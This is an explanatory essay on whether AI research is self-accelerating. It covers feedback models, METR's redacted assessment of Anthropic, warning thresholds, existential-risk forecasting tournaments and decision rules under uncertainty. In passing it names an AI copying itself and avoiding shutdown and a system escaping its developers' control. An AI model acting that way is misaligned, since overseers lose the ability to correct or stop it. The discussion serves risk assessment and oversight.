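Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats an improvement in AI research much as epidemiologists treat an infection. Imagine two identical laboratories, one of which receives a slightly better AI research assistant. The assistant helps to build a better successor, so the laboratory's lead may grow from one generation to the next. But each advance also uses up easy discoveries, so the lead may fade instead. The result depends on a reproduction number:

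R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, and χ is the share of that benefit left after testing, review and the rest of the development process. The last term, σ, is how much harder the same gain makes further progress.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gain could make research 10% more productive, that 60% of the benefit survives, and that progress gets 8% harder. R is then 6/8, or 0.75, and the lead fades. If quicker review raised the surviving share to 90%, R would be 9/8, or about 1.13, and the lead would grow even though the AI systems were no more capable than before. Burtsev therefore argues that the threshold depends on the whole research process and need not coincide with any particular level of intelligence. A company could cross it while people still did much of the work.

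R could also cross the threshold of 1 without anyone noticing, because a lead grows very slowly when R is just above 1. As in an epidemic, the minimum doubling time is the generation time multiplied by log 2 / log R, however fast research goes. With an R of 1.05 and six-month generations, the lead would take at least seven years to double, and ordinary progress would hide this growth. With an R of 2, it could double in little more than six months. The acceleration might become obvious only after further changes had pushed R well above 1.

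The opposite mistake is to infer from rapid progress that R is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, adding chips or staff speeds up research without changing R, because it brings forward both the gains and the harder problems. A steep rise in test scores is therefore weak evidence of self-amplification.

Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each unit of improvement in one leads to 0.4 units in the other. Their combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 even though each laboratory alone is below it. A number above 1 can fall back below it as easy discoveries run out, which would end the acceleration until someone found a new approach. Burtsev presents these scenarios to demonstrate a mechanism, not to make forecasts.

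### How close the feedback is to the threshold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how strong the feedback is now. They define self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (the computing power used to train a model). This differs from full automation, because even if AI could do all of a researcher's work at the same cost, progress might slow down as ideas became harder to find. Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion is therefore too strong.

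Their basic model contains two loops. Existing algorithms affect how easy it is to find better ones. They also make AI systems more capable, and those systems help researchers to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

direct effect of algorithms on research + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

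Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8%, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8, so percentage growth slows unless people add staff or chips. If 1% more capability sped up research by 0.9% instead, the total would be 1.12 and the acceleration would sustain itself. This total is the same quantity as Ord's exponent, and Burtsev's reproduction number crosses 1 under closely related conditions.

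Cunningham and colleagues applied the model to real systems using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculated that acceleration sustains itself only if each extra unit makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated an actual gain of about 9% per unit since the arrival of coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision. Over ten units, gains of 15% would multiply research productivity by four, and gains of 9% by about 2.4.

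By this estimate, AI research had not reached self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026. But the margin is not very reassuring, because both figures are rough and people judge their own productivity badly. Cunningham and colleagues also saw ample evidence that the gain per unit was rising, and they did not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct measurements come from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, the non-profit whose measurements of task length featured in the dispute over S-curves. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill work at METR, so the assessment is not fully independent of their study.

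METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

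Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives different answers depending on the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
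| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions varies. Changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The interval around the Ditlevsens' date for an Atlantic collapse had the same weakness, since it was valid only if their model was right.

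METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone were compatible with a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate. Data from newer, unreleased models made that explanation harder to defend and strengthened the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, so at least one well-informed forecast was probably too low.

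METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the speed doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old speed. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

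A company's progress also speeds up much less than its researchers' work does. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithmic progress sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need both compute and labour. In a simple model where compute and labour matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress with the same compute takes nine times the labour.

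Cotra estimates that labour would need to increase by a factor of four to nine, or perhaps ten because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The two figures are similar, but this proves little because METR regarded the polls, in which people voted with emojis, as very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute.

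Cotra also warns that if acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. METR's result does not establish that it does. Suppose that AI progress now runs at twice its old speed. If it stays there, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old speed. If it doubles again each year, they will bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years of progress. The first year is the same in both cases. METR compared the average speeds of two periods while Anthropic's staff and compute both kept growing, so it did not test whether the acceleration would continue without more of either.

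### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and which conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because rival developers could use them to speed up their own work.

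That reason is partly convincing, because publishing the methods that speed up research could add to the danger if laboratories can pass the threshold together by learning from each other. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the same information is commercially valuable and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, all of which are directly relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. Outside researchers found errors in the forecast of an Atlantic collapse by reanalysing public data, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can do the same with the redacted material.

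METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers therefore have to take the central conclusion partly on trust, though none of this shows that the estimate is wrong.

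### What could limit the acceleration

The oldest objection is that research has diminishing returns. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers because each discovery makes the next one harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software and AI algorithms follow the same pattern when AI's own contribution is left out. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 by 2026, or about 2.5 a year. But companies were adding staff and compute throughout, so we can't tell from this record what AI could achieve without those additions.

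Supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis reply that AI changes the supply of researchers, because a discovery that makes AI more efficient also lets the same chips do more research. The threshold measures whether this extra labour grows faster than the problems get harder. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding is relevant, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

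Even unlimited labour might not speed up research much if researchers were waiting for computers. If half the time in a typical project went on running experiments that AI could not shorten, making everything else instantaneous would at most double the pace of progress. If experiments took a fifth of the time, progress could be up to five times as fast. It therefore matters more whether AI can choose better experiments, and so need fewer of them, than how fast it writes code. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Trying more ideas is useful, but it also increases the demand for chips.

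If AI earns companies more money, they can buy more chips, which creates a slower loop through the economy. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that revenue at leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Power supplies and investors' willingness to lend could still limit this loop, and acceleration that depends on buying more chips is not self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

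A shortage of good training data could also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most improvements in algorithms let developers get more out of the same data. If so, data might not become a bottleneck. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding covers only one year at one company, and the models could still reach a limit later.

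Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. This is a good reason to doubt that a better model would transform hospitals or factories within months. It applies less to AI research, because the companies that build the models are also among their keenest users. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Slow adoption would also give little protection against a system that had escaped its developers' control, since its effects would not depend on people choosing to use it.

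Rising test scores might also not lead to broader ability. METR's result concerns well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable answers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms without getting much better at running a business or a laboratory. It might even get good at only some kinds of algorithmic work, and the rest would then slow the whole feedback loop.

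This objection weakens the argument for catastrophe more than the argument for acceleration, because the feedback loop needs only the skills used in AI research, whereas a catastrophe needs systems that can do serious harm. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early evidence that such contributions could come soon.

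### Warning thresholds set in advance

A company can decide beforehand how much acceleration should count as a warning, as Anthropic has done in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed rules for dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly result from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

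Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found its evidence inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. The report relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a negative one, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Similarly, the conclusion of the safety case for the RHIC collider held up even though some of the original reasoning was flawed.

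By August, Anthropic was less certain. In its second report, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was more tentative. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below a factor of two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. It also said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

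METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because a warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. That same week Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it had already done so.

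The disagreement is partly about the baseline. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. AI already gave some help in that period, so the true multiple might be higher than METR's. But METR also thought Anthropic's progress might have been unusually slow then, which would make the true multiple lower. A company that sets an acceleration threshold therefore needs to fix the baseline period and measurement method in advance.

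The policy also needs a rule for uncertainty. METR's main interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. If the interval keeps the same proportions, the central estimate will be about 1.4 when the upper end reaches 2, and about 2.5 when the lower end does. A company could act at either point, and a policy that specifies only "a factor of 2" leaves that choice until the company is under pressure.

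Progress is also getting harder to measure. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, with models scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to register further improvement. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same general difficulty with public models. Saturated tests can make progress appear to level off when it has not.

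Delays in assessment make the problem worse. METR took until 5 November, nearly four months, to publish its verdict on the models of 15 July. If progress had doubled in speed, those months would have brought more than seven months of progress at the old rate. A threshold based on speed also detects self-amplification late, because Burtsev's reproduction number can pass 1 well before progress looks unusual.

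Companies could get earlier warning by tracking the feedback itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Burtsev would add the length of each development cycle and how much of each improvement survives into the next model. Anthropic evidently has some of these figures, because the evidence it removed from METR's assessment included its estimates of algorithmic progress. If publishing the figures would help competitors, companies could regularly share them in confidence with a regulator or an independent evaluator, which could announce when the figures passed a limit everyone had agreed on beforehand.

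## How well forecasters judge catastrophic risks

Nobody can measure the probability that faster AI research will end in catastrophe, so people who want a number usually ask for someone's judgement, as climate researchers did about the Atlantic circulation. Ideally they would ask people who had correctly predicted similar catastrophes, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

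The closest substitute is a good record on ordinary questions. "Superforecasters" are people who finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament held by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, or later did very well on a public forecasting site. They mostly earned the title by predicting political and economic events less than two years ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and few short-run events are good guides to long-run ones. Karger and Tetlock then helped run a tournament designed with these problems in mind.

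### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The experts were not typical of their fields. The institute had looked for some of them at organisations that work on existential risk, and 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that pays a lot of attention to extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

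Participants first made their own forecasts and explained them in writing. They then joined teams, argued online and revised their forecasts, with prizes for persuasive explanations. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the others would say and earned more the closer they came.

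A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median forecasts for 2100 below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its article *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, a third article on AI that it wrote with Rose Hadshar, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

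| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The expert forecasts for each specific cause come from a few specialists in that subject: about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and 7 for pathogens. The two groups came closest to agreeing on the risk of a catastrophe from natural pathogens, for which there are centuries of records, but differed a hundredfold on the risk of extinction from engineered ones. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, found that across the tournament the groups gave similar answers where there were clear past data and disagreed about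 things that had never happened.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought rather than weighing it impartially, especially on questions that would be settled too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

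The format may also have been at fault. One participant recalled that feedback usually took more than a week. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### The first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions could be checked by 2025. Experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Language models also did better than expected on three standard tests. Across these four questions, experts had given the actual results an average probability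 of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The four results are not independent, because they all reflect the same rapid progress, so they are only weak evidence that the experts are better at forecasting AI.

Participants made the opposite mistake on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

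Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though not enough to beat the trend formula. These formulas do well because most things change slowly, so they would miss a tipping point or the start of an epidemic.

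The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and views on any of the long-run risks. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either the experts' 3% for extinction from AI or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress also does not fully explain why they worried less than the experts. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median chance given for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% in the tournament to 1% under this assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so the superforecasters' estimate with the assumption was still lower than the experts' estimate without it.

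### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried that it would. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had suggested the worried participants, who were all experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried participants spent a median of 31 hours, and their median estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

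Both groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet the institute calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of danger and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants cared more about whether research on controlling AI was succeeding, so evidence that persuaded one group would often not have persuaded the other.

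The sceptics and the worried participants disagreed less about whether AI would do great harm than about when. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human mental performance in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the worried participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

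### Newer panels

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 through 2023. The study measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. For example, a model trained with twice the computing power, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, represents a fourfold increase.

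The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the superforecasters' estimate rose. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that finding does not settle the question because it covers one company and uses a different measure.

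The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. A gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR warns that a few participants could shift some of these medians and that individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

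The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys a much larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are a few famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and OpenAI's AI agents solved one in September 2026. One early success can't refute a 60% forecast, but like the results of the 2022 tournament, it suggests that experts underestimate how fast AI improves.

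In May and June 2026 the panel considered catastrophes caused by AI, using the same 10% definition as the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for two scenarios:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

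Asking forecasters about each scenario separately distinguishes how dangerous they think powerful AI would be from how soon they expect it to arrive. Readers with better information about the speed of progress can then give more weight to the scenario they think most likely.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70%, experts 62% and the public 35%. The low extinction forecasts that superforecasters made in 2022 therefore probably didn't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

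### Scoring very low probabilities

Forecasters improve by finding out how wrong they were, but the usual scores hardly register mistakes about rare events. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that the true chance of an event is 1%, and that one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%:

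| Forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 |

If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten but gets a better score than one who says 1% in 99 cases out of 100. On average, the error worsens the score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, the same as saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50%.

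Another common rule, the logarithmic score, uses −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the event occurs, the forecaster who said 0.1% scores 6.9 and the one who said 1% scores 4.6, a much clearer difference. But each time the event doesn't occur, the evidence favours 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. It would take about 330 independent cases without an event to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

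Forecasts of human extinction are hard to test because there is only one Earth. Astral Codex Ten points out that surviving until 2100 would barely show whether 3% or 0.4% had been the better estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't require waiting for the outcome, but it rewards people for knowing what others think. Participants who scored well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, just five people, put it at 0.24%. But the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting each other. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together, so their scores may reflect how well they know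 each other's views more than how well they predict events.

### Answers that depend on the wording

The institute also surveyed members of the public about extinction. Those who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Percentages may make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, and long odds may remind them of lotteries. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had thought more about the risks or were more used to probabilities. But even a thousandfold effect would be larger than any gap between the two groups of forecasters in the table for 2100.

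Researchers can also misread the answers to their own questions. In an early LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23% if every respondent were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and they would then see no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute revised the report after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

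### Choosing a reference class

Good forecasters usually start with the base rate for a reference class, a set of similar past events, and then adjust it for whatever is different this time. The adjustment can be large even when the records are good. Tournament teams most often put the base rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at about 0.3% to 0.35% per year, which implies a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. Largely because of modern medicine, the median forecasts for natural pathogens were only 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biology experts.

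For rarer events, it is hard even to agree on the class. One tournament question was whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030. A forecaster could count every hostile use since 1945. Hiroshima and Nagasaki make two in 77 years, and over the next eight years this gives

1 − (1 − 2/77)⁸ ≈ 19%

Some participants treated the Second World War as an exception and counted only uses outside a world war. There have been none. A base rate of zero would imply that the event is impossible, so statisticians often add half an event to the record. This gives a rate of 0.5/78 a year, or a probability of about 5% over eight years. The superforecasters' median was 4%.

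The choice matters even more for extinction. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff applies the same half-event correction to inventions that once seemed threatening. If n of them have caused no extinction, the chance that the next one will is 0.5/(n + 1). This gives 0.6% if 81 inventions are counted separately, and roughly 6% if they are grouped into about seven broad categories. Both ways of counting are reasonable. Under either one, the number of past extinctions had to be zero, because otherwise nobody would be alive to count them.

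Freitas-Groff's weighted average is 6.7% for the class of cases in which a much more capable species appears, after which other species often die out. For known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, it is 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower. Overall, the estimates for extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows what a forecaster has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. The higher estimates depend mostly on comparing AI with the arrival of humans among other animals. The worried participants of 2023 started from that comparison, while the sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. Nobody can score either starting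 point as a forecast before 2100.

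## Rules for deciding when the probability is unknown

Governments may have to decide about a technology while forecasters still disagree about its dangers. Suppose that a new technology would bring benefits worth $1 trillion but might ruin civilisation. The government values that loss at $100,000 trillion, or about $12 million for each person alive. One group of experts puts the probability of ruin at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in a million. The government can approve the technology, forbid it, or delay it for two years, which would cost a tenth of the benefits. This hypothetical example shows where the main rules for such decisions differ.

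### Expected value

Economists usually choose the option with the highest expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The technology breaks even if the probability of ruin is 1 in 100,000, because the expected loss, 1/100,000 of $100,000 trillion, then equals the $1 trillion benefit.

| Probability of ruin | Expected loss from ruin | Expected value of approving |
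|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $0.1 trillion | +$0.9 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 trillion | −$99 trillion |
| Equal weight to both estimates | $50 trillion | −$49 trillion |

Even if the government gives the two groups equal weight, the pessimists' figure accounts for nearly all of the expected loss, so the result is not a compromise. The government should approve the technology only if it is more than 99% sure that the optimists are right. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, quotes a similar example from the economist Martin Weitzman. If one adviser tells you to insure your house against fire and an equally credible one tells you not to bother, you shouldn't toss a coin, because going without insurance would be a much worse mistake than buying it unnecessarily.

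Analysts can therefore calculate an expected value even when the probability is unknown. But the result can depend on whether they give a small group of pessimists a weight of 0.5% or 2%, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between those weights.

### Fat tails

Weitzman thought cost-benefit analyses of climate change had a deeper problem. They mostly used probability distributions with thin tails, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve), in which extreme outcomes are extraordinarily unlikely. A fat tail makes extreme outcomes far more likely. In *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) compared two distributions for how much the earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C.

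| Eventual warming of at least | Probability with a fat tail | Probability with a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 8°C | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The distributions are similar for moderate warming but differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C. Most evidence concerns moderate outcomes, so it does little to show which distribution is right. Even if the true distribution is normal, someone who has to estimate its spread from limited data should use a distribution with fatter tails, because the spread may be larger than the data suggest.

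Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, combined this point with the common assumption that each further loss hurts more the poorer people become, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The harm from extreme outcomes may then grow faster than their probability falls. In that case, the expected value of having a little more to consume in the future is infinite, and people today should sacrifice almost anything to provide it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

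To get a usable answer, he limited the worst possible loss by putting a value on the survival of civilisation. If that value is 1,000 times annual consumption, and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to prevent it. The answer depends heavily on the value chosen, and nobody knows how to choose it. The same formula gives 33% if the value is 100 times annual consumption, and 98% if it is 10,000 times.

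William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that a fat tail is not enough. A version of his argument uses two numbers. Let the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its normal level be cᵃ, and let the harm be proportional to 1/c^(α−1), where α measures how strongly people dislike risk. The expected harm is finite if

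a > α − 1

Suppose a is 3, so the chance of falling below a tenth of normal consumption is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of falling below a hundredth is 1 in a million. If α is 2, the harm is 10 units in the first case and 100 in the second. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.01 and 0.0001, so worse outcomes add less and less to the expected harm. If α is 5, the harm is 10,000 units and 100 million units. The products are then 10 and 100, and they keep growing without limit as the outcomes get worse.

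Nordhaus estimated the tail parameter a from economic collapses, mainly in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got values from about 2.3 to 4.5. If a is 3, the expected harm is infinite only if risk aversion, α, is at least 4, which he considered higher than economists normally observe. Weitzman used 2 in his numerical example. But a country whose economy collapses can still trade with other countries and receive aid from them, which would be impossible after a worldwide catastrophe. The record also cannot include human extinction, so it may make the tail look thinner than it is.

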